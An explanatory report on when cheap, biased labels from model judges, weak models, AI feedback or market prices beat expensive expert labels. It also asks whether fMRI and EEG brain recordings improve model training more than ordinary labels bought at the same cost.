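Suppose a developer wants to measure the average quality of a chatbot's answers. A model judge can score a million answers for almost nothing, so its average has negligible variance, but it is off by a fixed amount b. Experts charge $50 per answer. Their scores are right on average and have a standard deviation of σ. The expected squared error is b² for the judge and σ²/n for the average of n expert scores, so the experts are more accurate when

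n > σ²/b²

With σ = 1 and b = 0.1, the break-even point is 100 samples, which cost $5,000. With b = 0.02, it is 2,500 samples, which cost $125,000. At the break-even point, the paid result is only as good as the free one, and halving its error quadruples the total cost.

A weighted average of the two beats both. If the experts' average gets a weight of w and the judge's gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

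(1 − w)²b² + w²σ²/n

This is lowest when w = b²/(b² + σ²/n). The table gives root-mean-square errors for b = 0.1 and σ = 1, where the judge alone has an error of 0.1:

| Expert samples | Cost | Error, experts alone | Best weight on experts | Error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1,250 | 0.200 | 20% | 0.089 |
| 100 | $5,000 | 0.100 | 50% | 0.071 |
| 400 | $20,000 | 0.050 | 80% | 0.045 |

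Combining the judge with the experts gives the same error as adding σ²/b² expert samples. Here that equals 100 extra samples, which matters a lot to a developer who can afford only 25 expert samples and much less to one who can afford 400.

### When the bias is unknown

The best weight depends on the size of b, which the developer seldom knows. The developer can estimate b from the gap between the judge's average and the experts' average, but the estimate has a standard error of σ/√n, which is as large as the bias itself at the break-even point. Measuring a bias of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 400 samples, which cost $20,000.

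A model judge's bias can also change with small details of how the developer uses it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a model judge accepted or rejected answers after seeing a few examples of such decisions. When most of the examples were acceptances, its acceptance rate rose up to 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus, while an equal skew towards rejection had no such effect. The average of about three human judgements would be as accurate as a judge with a bias that large, because a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. But balancing the examples removed the inflation at no cost. The study tested only one judge with one answering model.

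The expensive signal may be biased too. If the experts' average is off by c, the break-even point becomes σ²/(b² − c²). With b = 0.1 and c = 0.08, it rises from 100 samples to 278, which cost $13,900. If c is at least as large as b, no number of expert samples is enough to break even.

Correcting a proxy based on a mistaken belief about its bias can make it worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected a judge for a supposed preference for long texts. On a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated with quality as scored by humans (0.79), and the correction reduced the judge's recovery of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. Recovery also fell on a second dataset, but its reference ranking came from GPT-4, which rewards detail, so people might not have agreed that the correction did harm. The paper recommends checking any correction against a small trusted set before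 using it.

### Using expensive labels to correct cheap ones

A developer can also use the expensive signal only to estimate the proxy's error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general statistical method. For the chatbot, the estimate is

average judge score on N answers + average of (expert score − judge score) on n answers

The second term cancels the judge's bias on average, whatever its size. When N is large, the variance of the estimate is close to the variance of the differences divided by n, so the saving depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the experts' across answers. Suppose the experts' scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.75 comes from real variation in quality, which the judge's scores reproduce, and 0.25 from the experts' own inconsistency. The differences then have a variance of 0.25, and 25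 expert scores ($1,250) give as precise an estimate as 100 would without the judge. If the judge gave every answer the same score, the formula would reduce to the experts' average and the judge would save nothing.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much any such method can save when scores are simply right or wrong. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, an unbiased method can make n human labels as informative as at most

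n / (1 − ρ²)

They also proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate at grading than the evaluated model is at answering. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it scores.

When a judge is weaker than the model, many of the answers it rejects are correct. Suppose a model answers 90% of two-choice questions correctly, and a judge that is 85% accurate makes its mistakes independently of the model's. The judge rejects 22% of the model's answers, but only 39% of those are wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answers' correctness, ρ², is about 0.26, so 743 human labels with the judge are as good as 1,000 without it.

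Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the possible savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts did slightly better. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight.

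The theorem covers only unbiased evaluation methods. The weighted average above can do better than the limit when b is small, because it accepts some bias in return for less variance. But accepting bias is risky when ranking models. Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, badly scrambled the ranking of a set of artificial models that were all at least as good as Claude Sonnet. When a model corrects a mistake it shared with the judge, it disagrees with the judge more often, so its score falls.

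### Repeated labels or new examples?

A developer with noisy annotators can spend money on several labels for each input or on labeling new inputs. If inputs are free, labeling new ones is usually better. With a flip rate of 0.3, one label on each of three inputs is worth 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 clean labels. If three people label the same input, the majority label is wrong 21.6% of the time and is worth only 0.32 clean labels.

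When inputs are expensive, it is better to label each one several times than to label more of them once. Suppose a medical scan costs $10 and each label costs $1. A budget of $1,430 buys either 130 scans with one label each, equivalent to 21 clean labels, or 110 scans with three labels each, equivalent to 35. At this flip rate, the two plans are equally good when an input costs about as much as a label.

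Heinecke and Reyzin compared the two plans in theory, counting only the cost of labels. Voting until every label is almost certainly right takes slightly more labels in total, because the number of votes per input must grow with the size of the dataset. They assume that a worker always gives the same answer to the same input, so the extra labels must come from different people.

The calculation changes if the model memorises its labels. At a flip rate of 0.3, three votes per input would cut the error rate from 30% to 21.6% for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example, while extra inputs would not help.

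Relabeling only the suspicious examples is more efficient. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and a model trained on them predicts the true class 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent of the annotators', its predictions differ from 26% of the labels, and 69% of those labels are wrong. Checking about a quarter of the dataset would then find 90% of the errors. The check would miss mistakes that the model has learned from the labels.

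Experiments broadly support selective relabelling:

- *Clean or Annotate* (2021) reserved part of a fixed budget for relabelling suspicious examples. This matched or beat both a single label for every example and three votes for a third as many examples.
- *ActiveLab* (2023) found relabelling vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong. However, the version that could relabel also used a different rule for choosing examples, which may explain some of its advantage.
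- *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that repeated labels for objects in images paid off only with training methods that model several annotators. Without such methods, the repeated labels cost a little accuracy.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) concludes that repeated checks always lower the noise rate. But in its model, mistakes are rare and independent, so the conclusion does not cover errors that annotators share.

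### Weak labels, expert labels or both?

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested ways to divide a budget between many weak labels and a few good ones. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, in notional dollars that stand for much larger sums. The tasks were language benchmarks turned into two-way choices, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. As in weak-to-strong training, a small model (Qwen-1.5 0.5B) supplied the weak labels and a larger one (Llama-3 8B) learned from them.

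The student trained on the weak labels first and then on a separate set of correct ones, so the second stage could undo errors from the first. The table gives the best average accuracy on three tasks at each budget, with and without two worked examples in the prompt:

| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with examples in the prompt | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
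| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three budget ranges. With very little money, it is best to buy weak labels, because the model learns little from a handful of correct ones. With enough money to train almost fully on correct labels, buying weak ones is a waste. In between, a mixture is best. At $257, weak labels make up 90% of the total but take only about half of the budget. At $1,025, they take about 4% of the budget.

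Random errors alone would not produce this pattern. By the squared law, a label that is randomly wrong 30% of the time is worth 0.16 correct labels, so at a tenth of the price it would be the better buy at any budget. But a model's errors are partly systematic, and buying more weak labels doesn't remove the systematic part. As in the break-even formula, bias matters more relative to variance as the amount of data grows.

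Having experts label the examples on which the student was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, but made no difference at the other budgets. With this method, the experts also can't start until the first stage of training finishes. Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers, which had helped in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, did not improve accuracy here. At $5, the only workable method was to put a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt without any training, which gave 58% accuracy.

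The dollar thresholds are out of date because larger models need fewer labels. On MMLU, 1,024 correct labels were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter model, while 256 were enough to elicit most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepted. Weak labels may therefore not be worth buying for current models on tasks they already know well. It is unclear whether this holds for tasks that challenge human experts, since all of these benchmarks resemble text that models see in pretraining. The prices also leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model, which would cost more than the largest budget. Leaving them out is reasonable if the weak model stands in for cheap human workers, but not if a developer plans to train a weak model.

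### Adjusting the mixture during training

A more recent method adjusts the mixture at every training step. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the weighted average from the break-even model to gradients. With n human labels per step, the best weight on the human labels is

B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias in the gradient from the cheap labels, and S is the part of the human labels' variance that the cheap labels can't predict. The formula assumes that cheap labels are almost unlimited. Unbiased methods always give the human labels their full weight, so their variance can't fall below S/n, however many cheap labels they use.

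In one experiment, 5% of the preference pairs kept their original labels and a weaker reward model, the teacher, labelled the rest. The table shows the accuracy of the reward models trained on them:

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Both, simply pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
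| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align was best every time, but the last row is suspicious. A teacher that agrees with people half the time on two-way choices provides no information, yet accuracy rose by five points with one. The method may have regularised the model, so part of the gain in the other rows may also not come from the teacher's labels.

Frankel and colleagues also tested the method with DPO, simulating the cheap labels by randomly flipping correct ones. With correct labels for 5% of pairs, the method reached 72%, compared with 68% for a model trained only on correct labels for 30% of pairs. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, it beat the unbiased correction by 1.5 to 2 points.

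### A series of increasingly expensive labels

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem with a series of increasingly expensive labels. The most expensive label is the one that matters, and the cheaper ones are side information, which can be useful even if they are badly biased. For example, if a judge always scores essays two points too high, a learner that sees both the judge's score and the correct score for a few essays can learn to subtract two.

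One way to use such a series is to correct each label with the next. Suppose a model judge costs $0.01 per answer, a graduate student $5 and an expert $50. The judge's scores have a variance of 1, the differences between student and judge have a variance of 0.25, and the differences between expert and student have a variance of 0.04. The estimate is the judge's average, plus the average difference between student and judge, plus the average difference between expert and student. To reach a standard error of 0.1:

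| Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Experts only (variance of 1) | $5,000 |
| Judge corrected by experts | $1,500 |
| Judge corrected by students, students corrected by experts | $770 |

The last plan needs only 8 expert scores, 68 student scores and about 2,770 scores from the judge. The second row assumes that the two sets of differences are uncorrelated. An extra level is worth adding only if it costs much less than the next level and predicts that level's scores well.

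### Mixing human and AI feedback

Adding a few human preferences to a large set of AI preferences hardly reduces the bias. With 1,000 human comparisons and 100,000 from a model, the pooled average keeps 99% of the model's bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) instead applies the correction from prediction-powered inference to DPO. The AI judge also labels the pairs that people have compared, and training subtracts the average difference between the loss under the AI labels and the loss under the human labels. If the human comparisons cover a different kind of answer from the AI comparisons, the method reweights the human comparisons to match.

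In tests on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, the correction worked better than simple mixing and nearly as well as training only on clean labels, although some of those "clean" labels came from models. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) found the same for image generators. The correction helped most when the synthetic labels were furthest from human preferences, as theory predicts.

Another approach is to choose whether a human or an AI labels each pair. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mix of human and AI labels, then searched for a good mix. Reward models trained on the chosen mix scored 7–13% better on RewardBench, a standard test, than those trained on either source alone. The gain was only 2–3% when the reward models had to pick the best of several answers.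 Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns.

The same idea applies to two automatic sources. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a fast reward model for most answers and passes uncertain cases to a slower, more expensive judge. This saves money when the reward model's errors are mostly in those uncertain cases. It doesn't catch the reward model's confident errors, such as a strong preference for flattery, so a developer would also need to check some randomly chosen cases.

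### Learning from real outcomes

Real events provide labels that are unbiased but extremely noisy. If an event has a 60% chance, the outcome is still only yes or no. The usual measure of a forecast p is the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On events with a 60% chance, a forecaster who says 60% beats one who says 50% by an average of 0.01, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1. It takes nearly 400 such questions for the average difference to be twice its standard error.

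Models can learn from outcomes despite this noise. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and 100,000 generated ones. Its Brier score on later questions improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when they combined seven forecasts per question. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices were more accurate than both models, with a score of 0.151.

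Standard GRPO made the forecasts far too confident because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 85% and 95%. The 95% forecast scores better by 0.02 if the event happens, and the 85% forecast scores better by 0.18 if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these gaps are equal, so training should favour neither forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1. The 95% forecast then gets the +1 nine times out of ten, which pushes the model towards certainty. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% when Turtel and colleagues dropped the division. They also showed the model each question only once, because it memorised the outcomes on a second pass.

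Market prices are a cheap proxy for the true chances. By the break-even formula, a price that is five percentage points off on an event near 50% is as accurate as the average of 100 outcomes. Since most events happen only once, training on prices might be more efficient at first than training on outcomes, but a model that only copies prices can't learn where they are wrong.

Later results are mixed. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 resolved events and tested it on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times larger scored 0.211. Before training, the model was barely better than always answering 50%, so some of the improvement may come from correcting its poor calibration. The authors' company generates training data of this kind.

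Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used more than 2,100 Polymarket questions to train a model that searches for its own evidence. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254, while Claude Opus 4.5, by then an older model, scored 0.256. The trained model cost about 5% as much. The difference in scores is too small to show which model forecasts better. If the score follows the usual definition, both also did slightly worse than a constant answer of 50%.

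Outcomes stop being unbiased if the choice of questions depends on the answers. A question such as "Will the minister resign this year?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a dataset of questions that have already resolved contains too many resignations. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains a model daily on the previous day's forecasts, uses questions that should resolve within a day and discards any whose outcome it cannot retrieve. If news of an event appears faster than confirmation that nothing happened, too many negative answers will be discarded, and the model will learn to overestimate how likely events are.

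## Do brain recordings add anything to cheaper labels?

Training on brain recordings has made some small speech models better at language tasks, but nobody has shown that it works better than spending the same money on ordinary labels. In the closest comparisons, researchers replaced the recordings with the internal activity of a text model, which costs very little, and got similar results. Brain data might still be worth buying for information that people can't put into words, but there is no evidence for this.

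### What functional MRI measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells. The scanner measures these changes in tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. The response is slow. *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026) puts its peak at 3 to 4 seconds after a burst of neural activity, while *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) puts it at about 6 seconds after the stimulus. Scanners typically take one image every 2 seconds. In one dataset, people read a new word every half-second, so each image covers four new words and also contains the response to many earlier ones. Researchers therefore use several seconds of text or audio to predict each image.

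The recordings are also very noisy. Vaidya and colleagues measured the noise with a story that each participant had heard ten times. They treated the average of the ten recordings as signal and the deviations from it as noise, which gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.139. The true ratio is probably lower, because the average still contains a tenth of the noise variance. Pure noise would give a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, by the method they describe. Correcting for this leaves a ratio of about 0.025, which is what binary labels would have if 42% were flipped.

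Some voxels are much more informative than others, so researchers estimate a noise ceiling for each one. There are two common methods:

- **Repetition:** the same person hears the same story several times, and the ceiling depends on how closely the recordings match.
- **Prediction between people:** a linear model predicts one person's activity from another's. This method counts any response peculiar to one person as noise.

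Researchers then discard the voxels with the lowest ceilings, since these add little but noise to training. Neither method detects every systematic error. For example, if a listener holds their breath at the same tense moment each time, both methods count the resulting change in blood oxygen as signal.

### The argument for recording thought

Text and ratings record the results of thinking, but brain recordings might also capture the process. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes two ways to use such recordings. In "reinforcement learning from human brain", a scanner or a cap of electrodes records people's brain activity while they judge a model's answers, and signals of value, confidence or surprise supplement their ratings. In "chain of thought from human brain", people are recorded while they solve problems, and a model learns when to switch approaches from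 signals that people doubt the one they are using or are considering another.

Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, reports no experiments with either method and leaves open how much data the second would need. Hard problems can take people days to solve, but a scan lasts a few hours at most. It is also difficult to infer what someone is thinking from which brain region is active.

According to Donoso, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) considers brain data worthwhile when it is cheaper to collect than behaviour or when it reveals information that behaviour can't. For most purposes, fMRI fails the first condition. The second is hard to meet because people can report much of what these methods aim to measure. In the memory study, for example, people's reports of how strongly they held a preference helped predict whether they would repeat it, and such reports cost almost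 nothing to collect.

Even a perfect measure of confidence may add little. Suppose a rater has a flip rate of 0.1 on half of their choices and 0.3 on the other half. Knowing which half each choice belongs to raises the average value of a label from 0.36 to 0.40 of a clean label, by the same calculation as for annotators with different flip rates. The brain recording would then be worth buying only if it added less than 11% to the cost of each label.

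### Brain-tuning a speech model

The main evidence that brain data can improve a model comes from Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*. They used public fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories totaling 6.4 hours, which gave 11,543 images per person. They fine-tuned three small speech models (Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes audio), each with about 90 million parameters.

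Brain-tuning works as follows:

1. Remove voxels with a noise ceiling of 0.4 or less. This left 30,000 to 50,000 per person, mostly in regions that process language.
2. Match each image with the audio that preceded it, allowing for the slow blood response.
3. Run the audio through the speech model, average its outputs and add a linear layer that predicts the activity of every voxel.
4. Adjust the linear layer and most of the speech model to reduce the squared difference between predicted and recorded activity.
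5. Stop when the loss on two held-out stories stops improving, then test the model on other tasks.

Moussa and colleagues trained a separate model for each person, so each model learned from about six hours of recordings.

Brain-tuned versions of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT predicted new recordings from language regions about 30% better than the original models did. Whisper did not improve significantly. No model got significantly better at predicting recordings from the primary auditory regions, which process basic features of sound.

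The models also improved on language tasks, including recognising speech, identifying which of 35 words someone had said, and working out which of 46 actions a spoken request called for. Every model improved on every task it attempted except recognising emotions, where one improved slightly and two got slightly worse. In the paper's graphs, the largest gains were in detecting which speech sounds a clip contained and in sorting sentences into three types. Neither task is an obvious test of understanding, since some of the sentences were written to reveal dialects and others to cover many sounds.

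Whisper's gains need particularly careful interpretation. Before brain-tuning, its scores were often close to chance, even though Whisper is a good speech recogniser. For most tasks, the tests applied a simple linear classifier to the model's internal activity, so brain-tuning may have made existing information easier for such a classifier to read without adding new information.

### What the controls rule out

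An improvement after brain-tuning could come from the extra training, from the audio or from the regularising effect of noise. Moussa and colleagues ran several controls to separate these explanations:

| Training target | Result on language tasks |
|---|---|
| Brain recordings with blocks of time shuffled | Generally worse than the original model |
| More of the model's original training, on the same audio | About the same as the original model |
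| Internal activity of Whisper Medium, a larger speech model | As good as the original or better, but generally worse than brain-tuning |
| Internal activity of Llama 2, a text model | Slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks with the largest gains |

Shuffling whole blocks keeps most of the recordings' smoothness over time but breaks their match with the audio. Because this control did worse than the original model, the gains from brain-tuning must depend on that match. However, the shuffled runs used the same learning rates and number of training passes as the runs on real recordings. Gentler training on shuffled recordings might have done less harm or even regularised the model, so the control doesn't measure the largest benefit that noise could give.

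The comparison with Whisper Medium shows that rich descriptions of the same audio don't all work equally well. It is only weak evidence that brains provide something larger models lack, because Llama 2, a text model, helped at least as much where brain-tuning helped most. Moussa and colleagues treat this result as evidence that brain-tuning improves a model's grasp of meaning. It is also evidence that a developer could get the same benefit without a scanner, but the text-model comparison covered only Wav2vec2.0.

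The gains may also be limited to small models. When Moussa and colleagues brain-tuned larger models on the same amount of data, the improvement on tasks shrank. More recordings increased the gains, so larger models may need more data, which would make the method even more expensive.

### Predicting brains and performing tasks

Most later studies measure how well a model predicts brain activity. Neuroscientists use such models to study how people process language, but predicting brain activity better does not show that a model has become more capable.

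Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained one model on brain recordings from three people who each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The trained model predicted brain activity up to 50% better than the original model. For people it had not seen in training, it needed only about a fifth as much data to match the original model's best predictions. It also worked on 16 people from a different dataset.

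Training on each person's recordings in turn worked better than averaging the recordings first. Averaging first would have reduced the noise but also removed responses that differ between people. Training can average out the noise without that step, as it can with other noisy labels.

The results were weaker on language tasks. Moussa and Toneva tested only speech sounds and sentence types, the two tasks where brain-tuning had previously helped most. The brain-tuned model matched a model trained on Llama 2's internal activity when all the recordings were used, but did worse with less data.

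*BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) compared brain recordings with a text model as sources of training data for predicting brain activity, the task that should most favour the recordings. Training a speech model on 18 to 20 hours of recordings from each of three people improved its predictions of their brain activity by 12.5%. When the speech model was instead trained on the internal activity of LLaMA, a text model, while LLaMA processed transcripts of the stories the participants had heard, the improvement was 11.1%. This is almost 90% of the gain from brain recordings, from a text model that was never trained on them. With three participants, the remaining difference is weak evidence that the recordings contained anything extra.

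The two versions also represented word meanings about equally well, though this was tested on the model's internal activity, not on practical tasks. Using brain data required no transcripts, which could matter for languages with few written records, but someone would still have to scan speakers of those languages.

Vaidya and colleagues later tested whether the benefit carried over to a different kind of recording. They tuned models on fMRI and used them to predict signals from 1,268 electrodes on the surface of nine patients' brains. Tuning reduced the remaining error by only 1.16% for slow changes in the signals and 0.6% for fast ones. The gain grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of stories, so each further gain of the same size would require about twice as many stories. They did not test the models on language tasks.

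### Removing brain alignment on purpose

If resembling the brain helps a model to use language, removing the resemblance should make the model worse at it. Merlin and Toneva tested this with three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama) and fMRI recordings of people reading.

Each model had two training objectives. The first was its usual task of predicting words. In the second, an added layer learned to predict brain activity from the model's internal activity, while the rest of the model learned to make this as hard as possible. The software did this by reversing the sign of the gradient as it passed from the added layer into the rest of the model. A control model was trained the same way, but with the brain images in shuffled order.

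The researchers compared the two versions only where the first had become clearly worse at predicting brain activity but not significantly worse at predicting words. They ran more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other language skills. Overall, the control model did better significantly more often than the first version. The result was clearest for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on one dataset and was inconsistent on the other, where the training had removed less of the resemblance.

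This shows that some of the information that predicts brain activity also helps with language, but not that brain recordings contain information that text lacks. Brain activity depends partly on the grammar and meaning of what people read, so removing everything related to brain activity from a model must also remove some grammar and meaning. The control could not reveal this problem because shuffled images have almost no relationship to the text, which leaves almost nothing to remove. A stronger control would remove information that predicts another text model's internal activity. If that did as much harm, the effect would not be specific to brain activity.

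Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain activity better. These models beat the shuffled control in every setting and the original model in most, but the original did better in some. The comparison with the original matters most to a developer, who could keep using the original model.

### Moral judgement

Safety researchers have a particular interest in moral judgement because people often can't explain their intuitions. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used fMRI recordings of people who read short scenarios and rated how wrong each action was. They trained four text models on these recordings and on ETHICS, a set of written moral questions with answers. The table gives mean accuracy on the ETHICS test questions, with the number of training runs in brackets:

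| Model | ETHICS and brain scans | ETHICS only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57.0% (35) | 58.3% (7) |
| BERT-large | 62.0% (28) | 59.2% (16) |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.6% (4) | 79.0% (18) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 52.9% (9) | 64.1% (3) |

The scans did not consistently help, but the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit because results varied so much between runs. For DeBERTa trained on ETHICS alone, the reported interval runs from 49.9% to 90.2%.

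A more basic problem is that the models did not get better at predicting the scans. For BERT-large, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.217 before training and 0.213 afterwards. Predictions were no better in regions linked to moral reasoning than in visual regions, which Karpov and colleagues included as a control. The models therefore probably learned little or nothing from the scans, so we can't tell from this experiment whether information from the scans would have improved their moral judgement.

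Training on the participants' own ratings would have been an important comparison, because the ratings came from the same people and scenarios as the scans and cost much less to collect. If the ratings had worked as well as the scans, the scans would have been unnecessary even if they had helped.

### Vision models and EEG rewards

Work on vision is older, but its practical value is also uncertain. Donoso cites a 2018 study by Ruth Fong and colleagues in which fMRI data improved a program that recognised objects. Karpov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Joel Dapello and colleagues that trained a vision model on recordings from macaque monkeys. The model became more similar to the human brain and harder to fool with images altered to mislead it. Greater robustness would be useful, but a fair test would compare training on brain recordings with standard ways of making models robust at the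 same cost.

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, is much cheaper than fMRI and responds faster, but it is vulnerable to systematic errors. A 2017 study by Concetto Spampinato and colleagues used EEG to guide an image classifier. Ren Li and colleagues later pointed out that participants had seen all the pictures of each class together in one block. A classifier could therefore identify the class from slow drifts in the recording, without using any response to the picture. When Li and colleagues showed pictures from different classes in mixed order, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

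Other researchers have used EEG as a reward signal for robots. A person watches a robot while a program looks for the brain's response to a mistake. Donoso cites several studies in which these signals guided learning but gives no effect sizes, so the review doesn't show how EEG compares with asking the person to press a button.

If the program misses 30% of the robot's mistakes and flags 30% of its correct actions as mistakes, Youden's J is 0.4. By the squared law for noisy labels, one error-free button press is then worth roughly 1/0.4², or six, EEG signals. EEG would be worthwhile if people could watch at least six times as many actions as they could rate by hand, or if they could not press a button at all. It might also suit people who already wear a headset for another reason. In these cases, EEG could meet Mineault and colleagues' first condition, that brain data should cost less than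 behaviour.

### What would the same money buy?

None of these studies compares brain data with ordinary labels at equal cost. Moussa and Toneva's training data came from about 48 hours of listening in a scanner. If scanning cost $600 an hour, those hours would cost about $29,000, not counting staff time. The same sum would pay for about 29,000 simple judgements at a dollar each. Training on a text model's internal activity instead would require a transcript of the stories and, in their experiment, about ten hours on two graphics processors.

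Brain-tuning may still be worth trying with public recordings, since the developer doesn't have to pay for scanning. The case for paying for new scans is much weaker. By the break-even argument in the previous section, a noisy signal is worth buying only if it corrects an error in a cheaper one, and nobody has yet identified an error in text or ratings that brain recordings correct.

Preference judgements would be a good place to look for one. People could choose between pairs of chatbot answers in a scanner or wearing an EEG cap, state how confident they were, and judge the same pairs again several days later. Researchers would average several later judgements to estimate each person's settled preference. They could then train a model on the first session in several ways:

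| Training data | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Choices only | The starting point |
| Choices, stated confidence and response times | What ordinary behaviour adds |
| The same, plus brain recordings | What the brain adds to behaviour |
| The same, plus shuffled brain recordings | How much of the gain comes from regularisation |
| More choices, bought for the price of the recordings | Whether the money was well spent |

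The third version would have to outperform both the fourth and the fifth. Each version would need its own tuning. All of them should include a text model's internal activity as an input or a target, so that we don't credit the brain recordings with information that text already provides.

The test should use people and questions that were not in the training data, because a model could otherwise learn one person's habits. The number of people matters more than the number of images. If the benefit varied between people with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a study would need about 16 people for an average gain of one point to be twice its standard error. Most of the brain-tuning studies had three to eight people.
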